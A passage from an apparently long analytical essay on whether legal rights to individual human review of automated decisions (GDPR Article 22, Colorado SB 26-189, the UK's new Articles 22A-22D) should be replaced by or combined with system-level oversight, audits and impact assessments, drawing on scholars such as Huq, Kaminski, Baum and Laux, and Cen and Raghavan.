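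This argument holds even if reviewers make no mistakes, so it is harder to answer than the one about error rates. But it depends on appeals being difficult. If a bank sent every refusal near the cut-off to a reviewer without waiting for a request, wealth would matter less. Huq considers limiting appeals to borderline cases, but still assumes the applicant has to ask.

### A right to a well-calibrated decision

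Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. Huq uses "well-calibrated" to mean that the tool is sound overall. At a minimum, its makers must not have trained it on flawed data, and it must meet the usual performance standards of its industry. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq says lawyers still have to work out what those require. Huq adds that a review should examine how errors fall on vulnerable groups and make designers justify their choices against the best available technology.

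Huq's account of enforcement changed somewhat. The 2020 article calls the right "justiciable", meaning that people could go to court over it. In the essay, Huq prefers a mandatory audit or an ombudsman to individual lawsuits, because the people who complain give a partial and possibly distorted picture of how a tool performs. Cary Coglianese, who endorses Huq's argument in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, similarly emphasises testing and validating a tool before a government uses it, then auditing it repeatedly.

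Article 14 of the AI Act alone would not provide what Huq has in mind, because a bank could appoint excellent overseers for a tool with a poor error rate. Article 15, which requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", comes closer. So a legislature that repealed Article 22 of the GDPR and relied only on Article 14 could not claim Huq's support.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

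Mashaw and Huq both assume that managing a whole system reduces its errors. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals over disability compensation and other benefits, ran a programme that offered an unusually good test of this assumption (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019, *Quality review of mass adjudication*). For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so the judge could correct the draft before issuing it.

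Cases were selected for review at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike on average, and any later difference between them would show the effect of review. Using administrative data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016, Ho and colleagues found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the higher court reversed the Board. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020), a companion article by the same four researchers, also reports that reviewed cases "fared no better".

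The researchers were also well placed to see why. David Ames had run the Board's quality review office, and according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*, the team interviewed officials and obtained internal records under the Freedom of Information Act. They concluded that the programme probably failed by design. The attorneys had to both correct errors and produce the Board's accuracy figure, and these jobs conflicted because recording more errors lowered the reported accuracy. Ames and his colleagues judged that the Board used the programme mainly to satisfy Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

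The problem persisted after it became known. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, later recommended that the Board write down how it calculates its accuracy rate and study whether its decisions are consistent. The Board disagreed with the recommendation to study consistency.

These findings are a serious problem for Mashaw's position, which depends on agencies wanting to find their own mistakes. Even an agency that looks for mistakes may look for only one kind. Anna Lou Dehavenon, who studied why New York City kept closing and reopening welfare cases for administrative reasons, named quality control as one of the causes and proposed removing its "pro-denial bias". An agency that counts only the payments it should not have made can improve its score by refusing more people.

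The veterans study is weaker evidence against Huq's argument because the Board's attorneys corrected drafts by human judges one at a time, whereas a bank that fixes a fault in its scoring software changes every later decision. The study's comparison could also miss benefits to all cases, for example if judges wrote more carefully because any draft might be reviewed. But a bank that audits its own software has the same reason as the Board to report good results, so the study supports making the auditor independent. It doesn't show that hearings work better, since every case in it was already an appeal. Ames and colleagues conclude that accuracy needs outside intervention, oversight by the people with a stake in the decisions, and internal management.

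### Why Article 14 might protect people better than the wording of Article 22

Another argument for system-level control starts from the human's role in the decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates two roles that lawyers and engineers often confuse. A human is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and corrective if the process runs by itself and they can step in to change it. Baum and Laux compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

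A bank employee can oversee automated refusals as a gate, where the software holds each refusal until the employee clicks "approve", or as a switch, where the software sends each refusal after ten minutes unless the employee stops it. The two jobs might look almost identical in the office, and the refusal letters might be the same, but if the employee goes home, the bank keeps refusing people only under the second arrangement.

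The wording of Article 22 seems to require a gate, because a decision is not "based solely on automated processing" if a human is a necessary part of it. An employee who clicks "approve" 500 times a day without reading anything meets that condition. Article 14 requires people who can oversee a system effectively, which Baum and Laux read as requiring a working switch and someone prepared and equipped to use it. Well-run oversight under Article 14 could therefore protect applicants better than that employee does.

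Most of Article 14's advantage over the text of Article 22 disappears in practice, because regulators and courts already refuse to count routine approval as human involvement.

Baum and Laux also divide corrective oversight by when it happens, which matters more for whether it could replace an individual right:

| Mode | What the overseer does | Can it change a decision already being made? |
|---|---|---|
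| Synchronous | Watches the system and can step in before a decision takes effect | Yes |
| Asynchronous | Reviews logs or results later and adjusts the system | No, only later decisions |
| Anticipatory | Sets limits in advance on what the system may do, and revises them | No, it shapes the decisions the system can reach |

Oversight is synchronous if the overseer can act before the decision takes effect, however long that takes. If the bank held its refusals until Friday and an employee checked the batch before posting them, the check would be synchronous. A check on Monday, after the letters had gone out, would be asynchronous and could help only future applicants.

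Two of the three modes therefore cannot help the applicant whose case is being decided, and the third helps only if the overseer notices the case in time. All three also leave out the reviewer whom Article 22(3) guarantees, who reopens a single decision at the applicant's request after it has taken effect. Baum and Laux limit their scheme to people involved while a system is running, so this omission is not a flaw. But even if their comparison shows that Article 14 is better than a rubber stamp, it does not show that Article 14 provides what an appeal does.

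Baum and Laux also warn against giving one person both roles. An employee who must approve each refusal is part of the process they are supposed to watch, and may find it hard to keep a critical distance. Where a bank cannot avoid this, Baum and Laux suggest adding a separate overseer who looks at the overall pattern.

### Two critiques that stop short of replacement

Some critics accept much of what Huq and Mashaw say about individual rights but still want to keep those rights. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, call Article 22 an "unenforceable second-class right". Its predecessor in the 1995 directive was rarely enforced and easy to get around, and when they wrote, neither provision had been central to a case before the EU's Court of Justice. People also have no right to find out about the human whose involvement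 supposedly takes a decision outside Article 22, so they can hardly judge whether that involvement was meaningful.

The paper's description of the individual right as "unenforceable" now looks too strong, because *SCHUFA*, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and the Dutch fine on Uber all came later. Enforcement is still very slow, though, as OQ found.

Lazcoz and de Hert propose making human intervention part of the organisation's own duty to comply with the GDPR and prove that it does. Before introducing scoring software, a bank would use a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR already requires for risky processing, to work out who would intervene and whether they could do it properly. It would repeat the assessment while the software was in use. Applicants could still contest a refusal, but the quality of the review would no longer depend on their complaining about it. This moves much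 of the burden from the individual to the organisation, as Mashaw wanted.

In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) call the right to an explanation a potential "transparency fallacy" because it may give people the illusion of a remedy. Using the right to see one's own data already takes much time and persistence, and they say that mainly journalists and insiders do so effectively. Even someone who gets an explanation may not be able to tell that a system is biased, because the bias may be visible only across all its users. The explanation may also come too late. Edwards and Veale compare this problem with online consent, where hardly anyone reads the privacy policies and agreeing to them now mostly protects the companies.

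An explanation of one decision may not reveal bias. A self-employed applicant who learns that irregular income lowered her score still cannot tell whether the bank treats self-employed people worse than equally reliable employees. Applicants might find out if enough of them pooled their explanations, but Edwards and Veale doubt that people will manage this without better legal means of acting together. They want more impact assessments and agencies that act on users' behalf, but still give individual rights "a firm place in the toolbox".

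### People whom a good system gets wrong

The main objection to replacement is that even a well-calibrated system makes mistakes about particular people. If a bank's software handles 100,000 applications and gets 98% of them right, it gets 2,000 wrong. An auditor might approve the system after finding that no available tool does better and that the errors fall evenly across groups. A wrongly assessed applicant would then have no grounds to complain about the audit and no other right to invoke.

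Huq replies that an error does not by itself show that anyone has suffered a legal or moral wrong. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that some of the people they convict will be innocent. On this view, whether Catherine Taylor was wronged depends on whether the system that classified her was flawed. The agency might also prevent more errors by spending money on testing the system than on reviewing cases like hers.

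The argument about money is strong where the budget is fixed and testing does prevent more errors. The comparison with criminal trials is much less convincing, because courts that tolerate some risk of wrongful conviction also let convicted people appeal. Accepting that a procedure will produce some unknown mistakes is different from leaving a mistake in place after somebody has pointed it out, as in Taylor's case.

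Defenders of replacement could reply that if the EU repealed Article 22 of the GDPR, people could still use the regulation to have inaccurate data corrected and then apply again. That might be enough for someone refused a loan. It would be less use to someone who had lost a place in subsidised housing to the next person on the list, and it would not help an applicant whose data was accurate but whose circumstances the software had misjudged.

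Huq's suggestion of an ombudsman could partly meet the objection, depending on the ombudsman's powers. An ombudsman who could reopen individual decisions would give applicants something to invoke, but would also restore a decision-level safeguard under another name. If the ombudsman could only investigate the tool, the 2,000 would be no better off. Huq does not choose between these versions.

A legislature persuaded by Huq might adopt a more modest version of the proposal, dropping the guarantee of a human reviewer but keeping the right to contest a decision, so long as the software could take account of new evidence and change the result. Huq's evidence about unreliable reviewers counts mainly against the right to human intervention in Article 22(3), and much less against the right to contest. Coglianese mentions that eBay offers an automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers,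 and that customers who use it are more likely to return than those who never have a dispute. Those customers had no human reviewer, but they could still raise their own case and get an answer.

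## The case for relying on individual review without system-level duties

Huq would keep duties on the system and drop the right to a human reviewer. In 2026, two governments moved in the opposite direction. Colorado repealed a law that would have required companies to manage the risks of their AI systems, and replaced it with one that relies mainly on notices and reviews for the people affected. The United Kingdom, which has no general AI statute, made it easier for organisations to use solely automated decisions as long as people can challenge them afterwards.

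### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of their race, sex, disability or similar characteristics.

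Colorado's law would have required a bank with a scoring system to have a risk management programme, assess the system's impact at least once a year and after any major change, and tell the attorney general if it found discrimination. These duties were narrower than human oversight under the EU's AI Act. Software that marked down the self-employed would have put the bank in breach of its duty of care only if it also disadvantaged a protected group. The law also did not expressly require the bank to appoint anyone who could stop the system.

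The 2024 Act already gave individuals rights too. A refused applicant could learn the main reasons, correct false data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

None of this took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it did, according to the National Law Review. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. In April 2026, in a case between the AI company xAI and the state's attorney general, a federal court barred the attorney general from enforcing the Act, or any law amending it, until the state had written its rules and the court had ruled (Armstrong and Vivek (2026), in *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note*). There is therefore no record of how well the system-level duties would have worked.

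### What SB 26-189 changed

Governor Polis signed the replacement, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

| | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments | At least once a year | No |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes, but a public notice is enough |
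| Explanation after a refusal | Main reasons | The decision and the software's role in it, within 30 days |
| Correction of false data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general alone | Attorney general alone |

Most of the individual rights in Colorado's new law were already in the 2024 Act, so the state did not create a new set of rights to make up for the loss of the system-level duties. The new law does define the rights more carefully. A reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the software's output.

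Colorado's right to review also covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR. The software only has to "materially influence" the decision, which means its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An applicant refused by a loan officer who relied on a score could therefore ask for a review in Colorado, but might have no such right in the EU.

SB 26-189 keeps some system-level duties. Developers must describe the training data and the system's known limitations to deployers, and give them instructions for monitoring the system. But the bill does not require the bank to do the monitoring.

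Colorado makes an exception for insurance, where it lets a system-level duty replace the individual rights. A separate state law makes insurers check their algorithms for unfair discrimination, and SB 26-189 treats insurers subject to that law as already complying in their insurance business.

### The "commercially reasonable" limit

SB 26-189 does not define "commercially reasonable", and the attorney general must adopt rules on the right to review by 1 January 2027. The first draft, published in August, listed factors for deciding when a review is reasonable. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the draft presumed that companies owe a review after severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs. The law firm Seyfarth adds that, where feasible, the reviewer would have to be independent of the original decision-maker and able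 to work without the software's help. A revised draft came out on 6 October.

The limit could weaken the right most where the software is worst. If a fault leads a bank to wrongly refuse 5,000 people instead of 50, offering them all a review might cost 100 times as much, and the bank would have a better argument that it cannot reasonably offer one. The final rules could prevent this by excluding costs caused by the company's own faulty system.

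### Why Colorado dropped the system-level duties

SB 26-189 contains no explanation of the change. Its only declaration of purpose is that disclosures should give people "meaningful and understandable information" about decisions, so the reasons have to come from the debate around the bill.

Businesses had criticised the 2024 Act's risk management and impact assessment duties as too broad, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) records that state agencies disagreed about which of their systems the Act covered. The courts' administrators thought it covered the software that gives people on probation a risk score. They asked for seven full-time posts to comply with the Act, but the budget committee gave them only half a post.

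These complaints about cost and uncertainty could justify dropping system-level duties even if individual review catches fewer mistakes. They address whether individual review should replace those duties but leave open whether it would be as effective.

### Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, in its own law. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with four new ones, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

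Article 22A sets a statutory test of meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling.

Article 22B still restricts significant decisions that software makes alone using sensitive data. They are allowed only if the person has explicitly consented, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision either is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law.

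Article 22C sets out the safeguards for every significant decision that software makes alone. The organisation must give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Article 22D lets ministers add to those safeguards by regulation, with Parliament's approval. They can also specify what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. A regulation that counted a brief check as meaningful would remove the safeguards from every decision that had received one.

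Under the old Article 22, a bank needed one of three exceptions before software alone could refuse a loan. Now, a bank that uses no sensitive data can usually rely on its legitimate interests, unless the applicant's interests outweigh them. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The ICO opened a consultation on updated guidance on 31 March 2026.

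The UK is a less pure example than Colorado because other parts of its data protection law still apply to whole systems. A bank must complete a data protection impact assessment before it uses software to make significant decisions based on extensive profiling, and must review the assessment if the risk changes. It must also build data protection into the system's design, use accurate data, treat people fairly and be able to prove that it does all this. The law firm Kennedys recommends in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* that impact assessments now cover the criteria in Articles 22A to 22C.

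None of these duties depends on a complaint, but unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, they do not require a trained overseer who can stop the system.

### The argument for duties tied to decisions

Supporters say laws like these regulate what happens to people. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) says SB 26-189 moves the focus from the technology to the "real-world outcomes" it produces. A company whose software harms nobody would have owed a yearly impact assessment under the 2024 Act, but under SB 26-189 most of its work begins only when somebody gets a bad result.

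That should also make the law cheaper for organisations that make few decisions. A charity that uses software to refuse three housing applicants a year would carry out at most three reviews. The saving is limited, though, because the 2024 Act already exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from risk programmes and impact assessments. SB 26-189 has no exemption for small organisations, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*.

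Decision-level duties can also be clearer than system-level ones. Anyone can check whether a letter arrived within 30 days, but lawyers could argue for years about whether a bank took reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination. However, the most important right in SB 26-189 depends on what is "commercially reasonable", a standard hardly more exact than "reasonable care".

I think a better argument is that individual duties can force companies to understand their systems. The August draft rules from the Colorado Department of Law (2026) would put a company in breach if it could not explain how its software influenced a decision. A bank that had to explain every refusal would need to know something about how its scores work, and if it kept losing reviews, it would have a financial reason to fix the cause. System-level duties can instead turn into paperwork, as quality review did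 at the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

The UK trade body techUK makes a similar case in its *Briefing on automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*. It argues that most automated decisions carry little risk, citing personalised services, faster logins and initial credit eligibility checks. The first two are weak examples because their effects would rarely have been serious enough to fall under the old Article 22. Credit checks did fall under it, but they may not be low-risk, since *SCHUFA* suggests that an early score can settle whether someone gets a loan.

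Individual duties may not be cheap either. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that Colorado's plan to make companies name every source of their data is "operationally infeasible". The Chamber wants at least a year to comply and complains that the state has not published an estimate of the costs. Some of these costs come from the draft rules rather than SB 26-189 itself, but a right to an explanation requires some rules about what to explain.

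### People who never learn that software decided

People can't use a right to review if they don't know they have it. In the UK, the safeguards in Article 22C apply only if a decision is solely automated, and the organisation is the first to judge whether it is. If a bank wrongly believes that its staff are meaningfully involved, it will send an ordinary refusal letter, and the applicant will have no particular reason to ask for a human.

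Colorado deals with this better because the company must contact people after a bad result without waiting for them to ask, even if a human made the final decision. In one example from the August draft, an employer uses software to choose 10 of 87 applicants to interview, and the other 77 receive a notice.

The company can still avoid sending notices by deciding that its software did not materially influence the result. The October draft therefore presumes influence if the decision-maker saw an output about the person and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion without the software. That is true, but the company can rebut the presumption with evidence of how its reviewers work. It seems fair to make the company produce that evidence, because the applicant has no access to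 it.

Other people get no notice because SB 26-189 does not cover them. It excludes fraud prevention, and it covers work only where there is, or may be, an employer-employee relationship. The drivers whose accounts Uber blocked on suspicion of fraud would probably have had no rights under it.

Notices also do not show applicants that the same fault has affected other people. Suppose a fault leads a bank to wrongly refuse 200 self-employed people, and ten of them ask for a review and win. Neither law expressly requires the bank to reopen the other 190 cases. In the UK, the duties of fairness and accuracy at least give those applicants an argument that it should. In Colorado, they would have to rely on other laws, and discrimination law does not generally prohibit treating people worse because they are self-employed.

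Defenders of individual review could reply that the law can require review without a request. The UK already does this in some police cases. If telling a suspect about an automated decision would harm an investigation, for instance, the police can skip the usual safeguards, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Extending this to every refused loan would protect applicants who never learn of the automated decision, but it would remove much of the cost advantage, since the bank would have to review every refusal instead of only the contested ones.

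### Who enforces the right

If a Colorado bank ignores a request for human review, the applicant cannot sue under SB 26-189, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

The state has set aside little money for this. McLeer (2026) reports in *SB26-189 JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* that the required funding fell from $100,403 to $46,190 after new information from the Department of Law. Armstrong and Vivek say the money pays for 0.4 of a post for one year, to write the rules. After that, complaints about automated decisions will compete with the department's other complaints about deceptive trade practices. The attorney general's office has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, according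 to Crenshaw. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer groups argued in October that companies could use parts of the draft rules to evade responsibility.

But the 2024 Act had the same problem, because it also relied on the attorney general alone, and a careless impact assessment is harder to detect than a missing letter. The penalties for missing letters could also be large, at up to $20,000 per violation. An employer that failed to notify 77 rejected applicants could owe up to $1.54 million if a court counted each applicant as a separate violation.

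Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, and SB 26-189 stops developers and deployers from using contracts to shift their liability for discrimination onto each other. But proving discrimination usually requires evidence about many decisions, and the 2024 Act's impact assessments would have produced some of that evidence. SB 26-189 requires companies to keep only the records they need to prove they complied with it, and because it doesn't require bias testing, those records need not include any test results.

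The enforcement objection is weaker in the UK, where people can complain to the ICO, claim compensation or ask a court to order an organisation to respect their rights. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* says that the 2025 Act expanded the ICO's powers and introduced new complaint-handling rules, which began on 19 June 2026. Going to court over a small loan would still rarely be worth the cost, so most applicants would depend on the bank's own review or the regulator.

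## The case for requiring both

Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, argues that a legislature needs both individual due process rights and regulation of the system as a whole, because people want automated decisions regulated for several different reasons and neither regime addresses all of them. The main example is the GDPR, which gives individuals rights under Article 22 and also imposes duties that apply without anyone invoking them, such as carrying out data protection impact assessments.

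### Three purposes of regulation

*Binary Governance* describes the dominant rationale for regulating automated decisions as instrumental, aimed at reducing errors and bias. It links this rationale to system-level tools such as audits, technical requirements and oversight boards.

Dignitary reasons concern respect for the person, and Kaminski separates three versions. The first, which is mostly European, is that an organisation that lets a machine decide about people treats them as objects, however good the decisions are. The second is that judging someone by correlations found in similar people fails to treat them as an individual. The third is about autonomy, since profiling can narrow the choices people see, and secret profiling makes it possible to manipulate them. Kaminski mentions the anger at Cambridge Analytica, a firm that targeted American voters before the 2016 election.

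Justificatory reasons concern whether the decision-making process is legitimate, and Kaminski connects them to the rule of law. For example, when a driver speeds to the hospital in an emergency, a speed camera records only the speed, but a police officer can decide that the emergency matters too.

| Purpose | A refused applicant's complaint | What system-level oversight can do | What an individual right can do |
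|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | The bank made a mistake | Find and correct faults that affect many people | Correct her refusal, if she asks |
| Dignitary | Nobody considered her as a person | Little, because she cannot invoke it | Give her a hearing |
| Justificatory | The bank had no good reason | Check that the scoring rule uses acceptable grounds | Give her reasons that she can dispute |

Kaminski concludes that only individual rights can fully address the dignitary and justificatory concerns. This is more convincing for dignity than for justification. An overseer who doesn't know the applicant exists cannot give her a hearing. But a regulator could decide for everyone at once whether a bank may hold irregular income against people, because that is a question about the rule. The individual right matters most when the rule is acceptable and the case is unusual, as with the drive to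 the hospital.

Giving reasons also takes more than disclosing how the software works. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people need to understand why a decision is correct, and that this serves fairness and contestability better than openness about an algorithm's inner workings. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that its software deducted 40 points for her irregular income. She now knows how the software reached its result, but not why irregular income should count against her.

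Kaminski's argument does not depend on system-level oversight and individual rights catching more errors together than either would alone. Even if a bank's overseers and reviewers caught exactly the same wrongful refusals, only the reviewers would give applicants a hearing.

### Why oversight run by companies may need complainants

Kaminski also has an argument for people who care only about errors. The GDPR's system-level duties rely on what Kaminski calls collaborative governance, in which regulators and companies share the work of setting and applying the rules. Ideally, a company would discuss its impact assessment with the regulator and with outsiders such as affected people or campaign groups. In practice, Kaminski finds, companies mostly use the assessments internally or, at most, discuss them with regulators. Such a regime could easily come to favour the companies, and outsiders who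 suspected this would have little evidence to check.

Individual rights can let some outsiders take part in oversight. An applicant can get information about why she was refused, and journalists or campaigners can combine it with other people's to find a pattern. Publicity may then push the company to change, or a regulator may act. Kaminski adds that the public may respond more readily to one person's story than to an agency's statistics. The GDPR's transparency rights therefore have a "dual role", serving the person who uses them and making the company answerable for the whole system.

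Combining individual disclosures is roughly how the drivers' joint complaint against Uber worked. Kaminski admits that this approach is costly and slow, and leaves open whether the GDPR's disclosures are good enough for it.

The argument shows that company-run oversight needs outsiders, but they don't have to be people exercising individual rights. Kaminski says the rights must fill this role "absent policy changes". A legislature could make such a change by requiring companies to publish their impact assessments, or by letting any charity complain about a system, as Article 85 of the AI Act does.

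In a later paper, *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri propose a group right to contest AI systems. Self-employed applicants could use such a right to challenge the scoring model itself. That might help people who never asked for a review of their own refusal, and so address a serious gap in the Colorado and UK laws. The right would be hard to classify as either an individual right or system-level oversight, because the people affected would invoke it but the remedy would change the system.

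### What a challenge needs from the system

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes that individuals in the United States have a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to system-level rules. It classifies procedures for contesting decisions by whether the law sets precise rules or a general standard, and by whether it guarantees only a procedure or also gives people substantive rights, which help determine who should win.

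Article 22(3) of the GDPR sets a general procedural standard. It guarantees a chance to contest the decision but doesn't specify the steps or the grounds for success. The US Fair Credit Billing Act, one of Kaminski and Urban's case studies, is much more specific. For disputed credit card charges, it sets deadlines and defines what counts as a billing error.

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, a bank can listen to an applicant it has refused, reconsider and refuse her again, because the article does not specify when a refusal is wrong. A stronger right would need a test for wrongful refusals, such as whether the bank relied on a debt she had repaid years ago. The bank's overseers could then apply that test to the whole scoring system before anyone complained, so strengthening the individual right would also give them a clearer standard.

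The applicant also needs evidence, and much of it has to come from work the bank did earlier. Kaminski and Malgieri (2019), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, argue that the impact assessment can connect the two regimes, since it is a way of governing the system and can also count as one of the "suitable safeguards" that Article 22 requires. They want companies to use it to produce "multi-layered explanations". According to a summary of *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR*, these include general information about the algorithm, explanations of how it treats groups, and legal justification.

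For the bank, the general layer might describe what data the model uses, and the legal layer would explain why the law allows the bank to use income patterns. The group layer might compare self-employed applicants with employees who repay equally often. This would provide the comparison with other applicants that Edwards and Veale said individual explanations lack. But Kaminski and Malgieri are asking companies to do this voluntarily, and a bank whose group comparison looked bad would have a strong reason not to disclose it.

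South Africa's data protection law gives people remedies similar to the GDPR's, but Bronstein (2022) points out that it rarely requires organisations to create or keep documentation and has no equivalent of the GDPR's impact assessment. A South African applicant could contest a bank's refusal and find that the bank had never recorded why it built its model as it did. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that people need this kind of information because they may challenge the decision to use an algorithm as well as the algorithm's output.

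Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) goes further and makes contestability a requirement at every stage of a system's life. Almada starts from the practical limits of the right to human intervention. People may lack the information to use it, and the human who intervenes may bring new biases. Almada writes that designers should, at a minimum, build a system so that "users and third parties" can effectively seek human intervention, a passage that *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes.

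Suppose the bank's software overwrites its records every night and its supplier updates the model weekly. By the time an applicant complains, a reviewer can no longer work out why the software refused her. If the designers had planned for challenges, the software would have kept her data and the version of the model it used, and the reviewer could rerun the application with her correct income. The AI Act's logging duty could help, though the Act does not give the applicant a right to read the logs.

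These are good reasons to expect each regime to help the other, but they are mostly based on how the regimes are designed to work. In practice, a bank can keep excellent records and still ignore what its complaints reveal.

### The right to be an exception

Kaminski's second dignitary concern, that statistics fail to treat people as individuals, is too imprecise for a court to apply as it stands. Cen and Raghavan (2022) try to make it more exact in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*. They argue that an organisation should not presume a rule suits someone just because it is accurate on average. Before using the rule to harm a person, the organisation must take care to establish that the person is not an exception, and it owes more care when the harm is more serious.

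They propose three factors for judging whether it has done so:

- **Individualization** is how much relevant information the rule takes into account. A computer science department that admits graduate students only by their degree subject and grades will miss good applicants with another degree and years of relevant work.
- **Uncertainty** is how unsure the prediction is. More information can reduce some of it, but some remains because the future isn't settled yet.
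- **Harm** is what the decision could do to the person. The greater the harm, the more individualization and certainty the organisation needs.

Cen and Raghavan's most extreme example is a rule that predicts at birth whether a baby will commit murder. Even if the rule used every available fact, the child's future would be too uncertain to justify locking the child up. More data does not always help in ordinary cases either. If a medical tool predicts a patient's health from similar past patients, adding height and weight at every age leaves fewer patients who count as similar.

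For example, a bank's model might be right about 98% of applicants, but its data might include only a dozen people with an income pattern like one applicant's. The model estimates a 30% chance that she will default, though the data are consistent with anything from 5% to 60%. The bank could reasonably refuse her a small overdraft without further inquiry, but if the loan would save her home, it should at least ask for her tax returns before relying on the score. The 98% figure is an average over all applicants, so it can't determine what the bank should do in either case.

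Cen and Raghavan agree with Huq that an error does not by itself prove a wrong, but they add that a correct result does not prove the decision was justified. A judge who sentenced people by flipping a coin would get some sentences right, but the method would still be unacceptable. This matters because a mistake is often impossible to prove. A defendant held in jail until trial cannot show that he would have turned up, and a refused loan applicant cannot show that she would have repaid.

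A Wisconsin court consulted a risk score whose method was a trade secret before sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the score infringed his right to an individualized sentence. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge, partly because he could have denied or explained the information that went into the score. Cen and Raghavan object that this put an enormous burden of proof on him, and that the score's general accuracy did not show that it suited his case.

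The proposal would divide the burden of proof differently, using a procedure from American employment discrimination law. The person would first have to show that the organisation neglected one of the factors. The organisation could respond that doing better would have taken significant resources or done disproportionate harm to others. The person could then win by proposing a workable alternative.

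Unlike discrimination law, this right would protect people who do not belong to any recognised group. Cen and Raghavan point out that exceptions often do not follow demographic lines. They also worry that the same person could lose repeatedly. Different recruiters make different mistakes, but if many employers use the same hiring software, an applicant it underrates may get no interviews anywhere.

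The proposal would need both system-level oversight and individual rights. Under the oversight, the organisation would have to assess the harm, justify how much its rule takes into account and show how it handles uncertainty before using the rule on anyone. The individual could then contest the result. A human reviewer is not strictly necessary, since software could flag uncertain cases and ask for more information, but Cen and Raghavan note that people can consider new facts that a model with fixed inputs cannot. That gap has probably narrowed since they wrote, because a bank could now have a language model read an applicant's letter.

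They advise erring on the side of less harm when uncertainty is too high, but this is harder when people compete for scarce places. An employer that can interview only 10 of 87 applicants cannot give one an interview without rejecting another. It could still read the uncertain applications more carefully, but that would protect applicants much less than a presumption in their favour.

### Whether people care who decides

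Huq suspected that the wish for a human decision-maker was little more than a matter of taste. If people mostly want accurate decisions and don't mind who makes them, the argument from dignity might seem like one that lawyers have imposed on everyone else.

Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch describe a survey of about 4,000 people in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* Each person considered one of four decisions, about a coffee shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. The survey randomly assigned them a human or an algorithm to make the decision, described the cost, speed and accuracy of each, and let them switch.

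Overall, 52.2% of people chose the algorithm over a human. For the loan, 58.4% chose the algorithm, but 56% wanted a human to decide on the traffic fine. When one option made many errors and the other few, 74% picked the more accurate one, and when the two were equally accurate, people split almost evenly. But when they had no information about accuracy, 65% chose the human. Some of the demand for humans may therefore be a precaution against bad software. A system-level duty to publish error rates could reduce that demand, and in that respect system-level oversight and individual rights would be substitutes.

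*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) found something similar when about 9,000 people chose between pairs of decision-makers for bail and bank loans. Respondents cared most about how few defendants committed crimes or how few borrowers defaulted, and least about whether wrongful refusals fell equally on white and minority people. This is awkward for supporters of individual rights and equally so for supporters of audits, since equal error rates are one of the main things auditors check. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), an online experiment on redistributing money, most participants preferred an algorithm to a human, contrary to earlier research.

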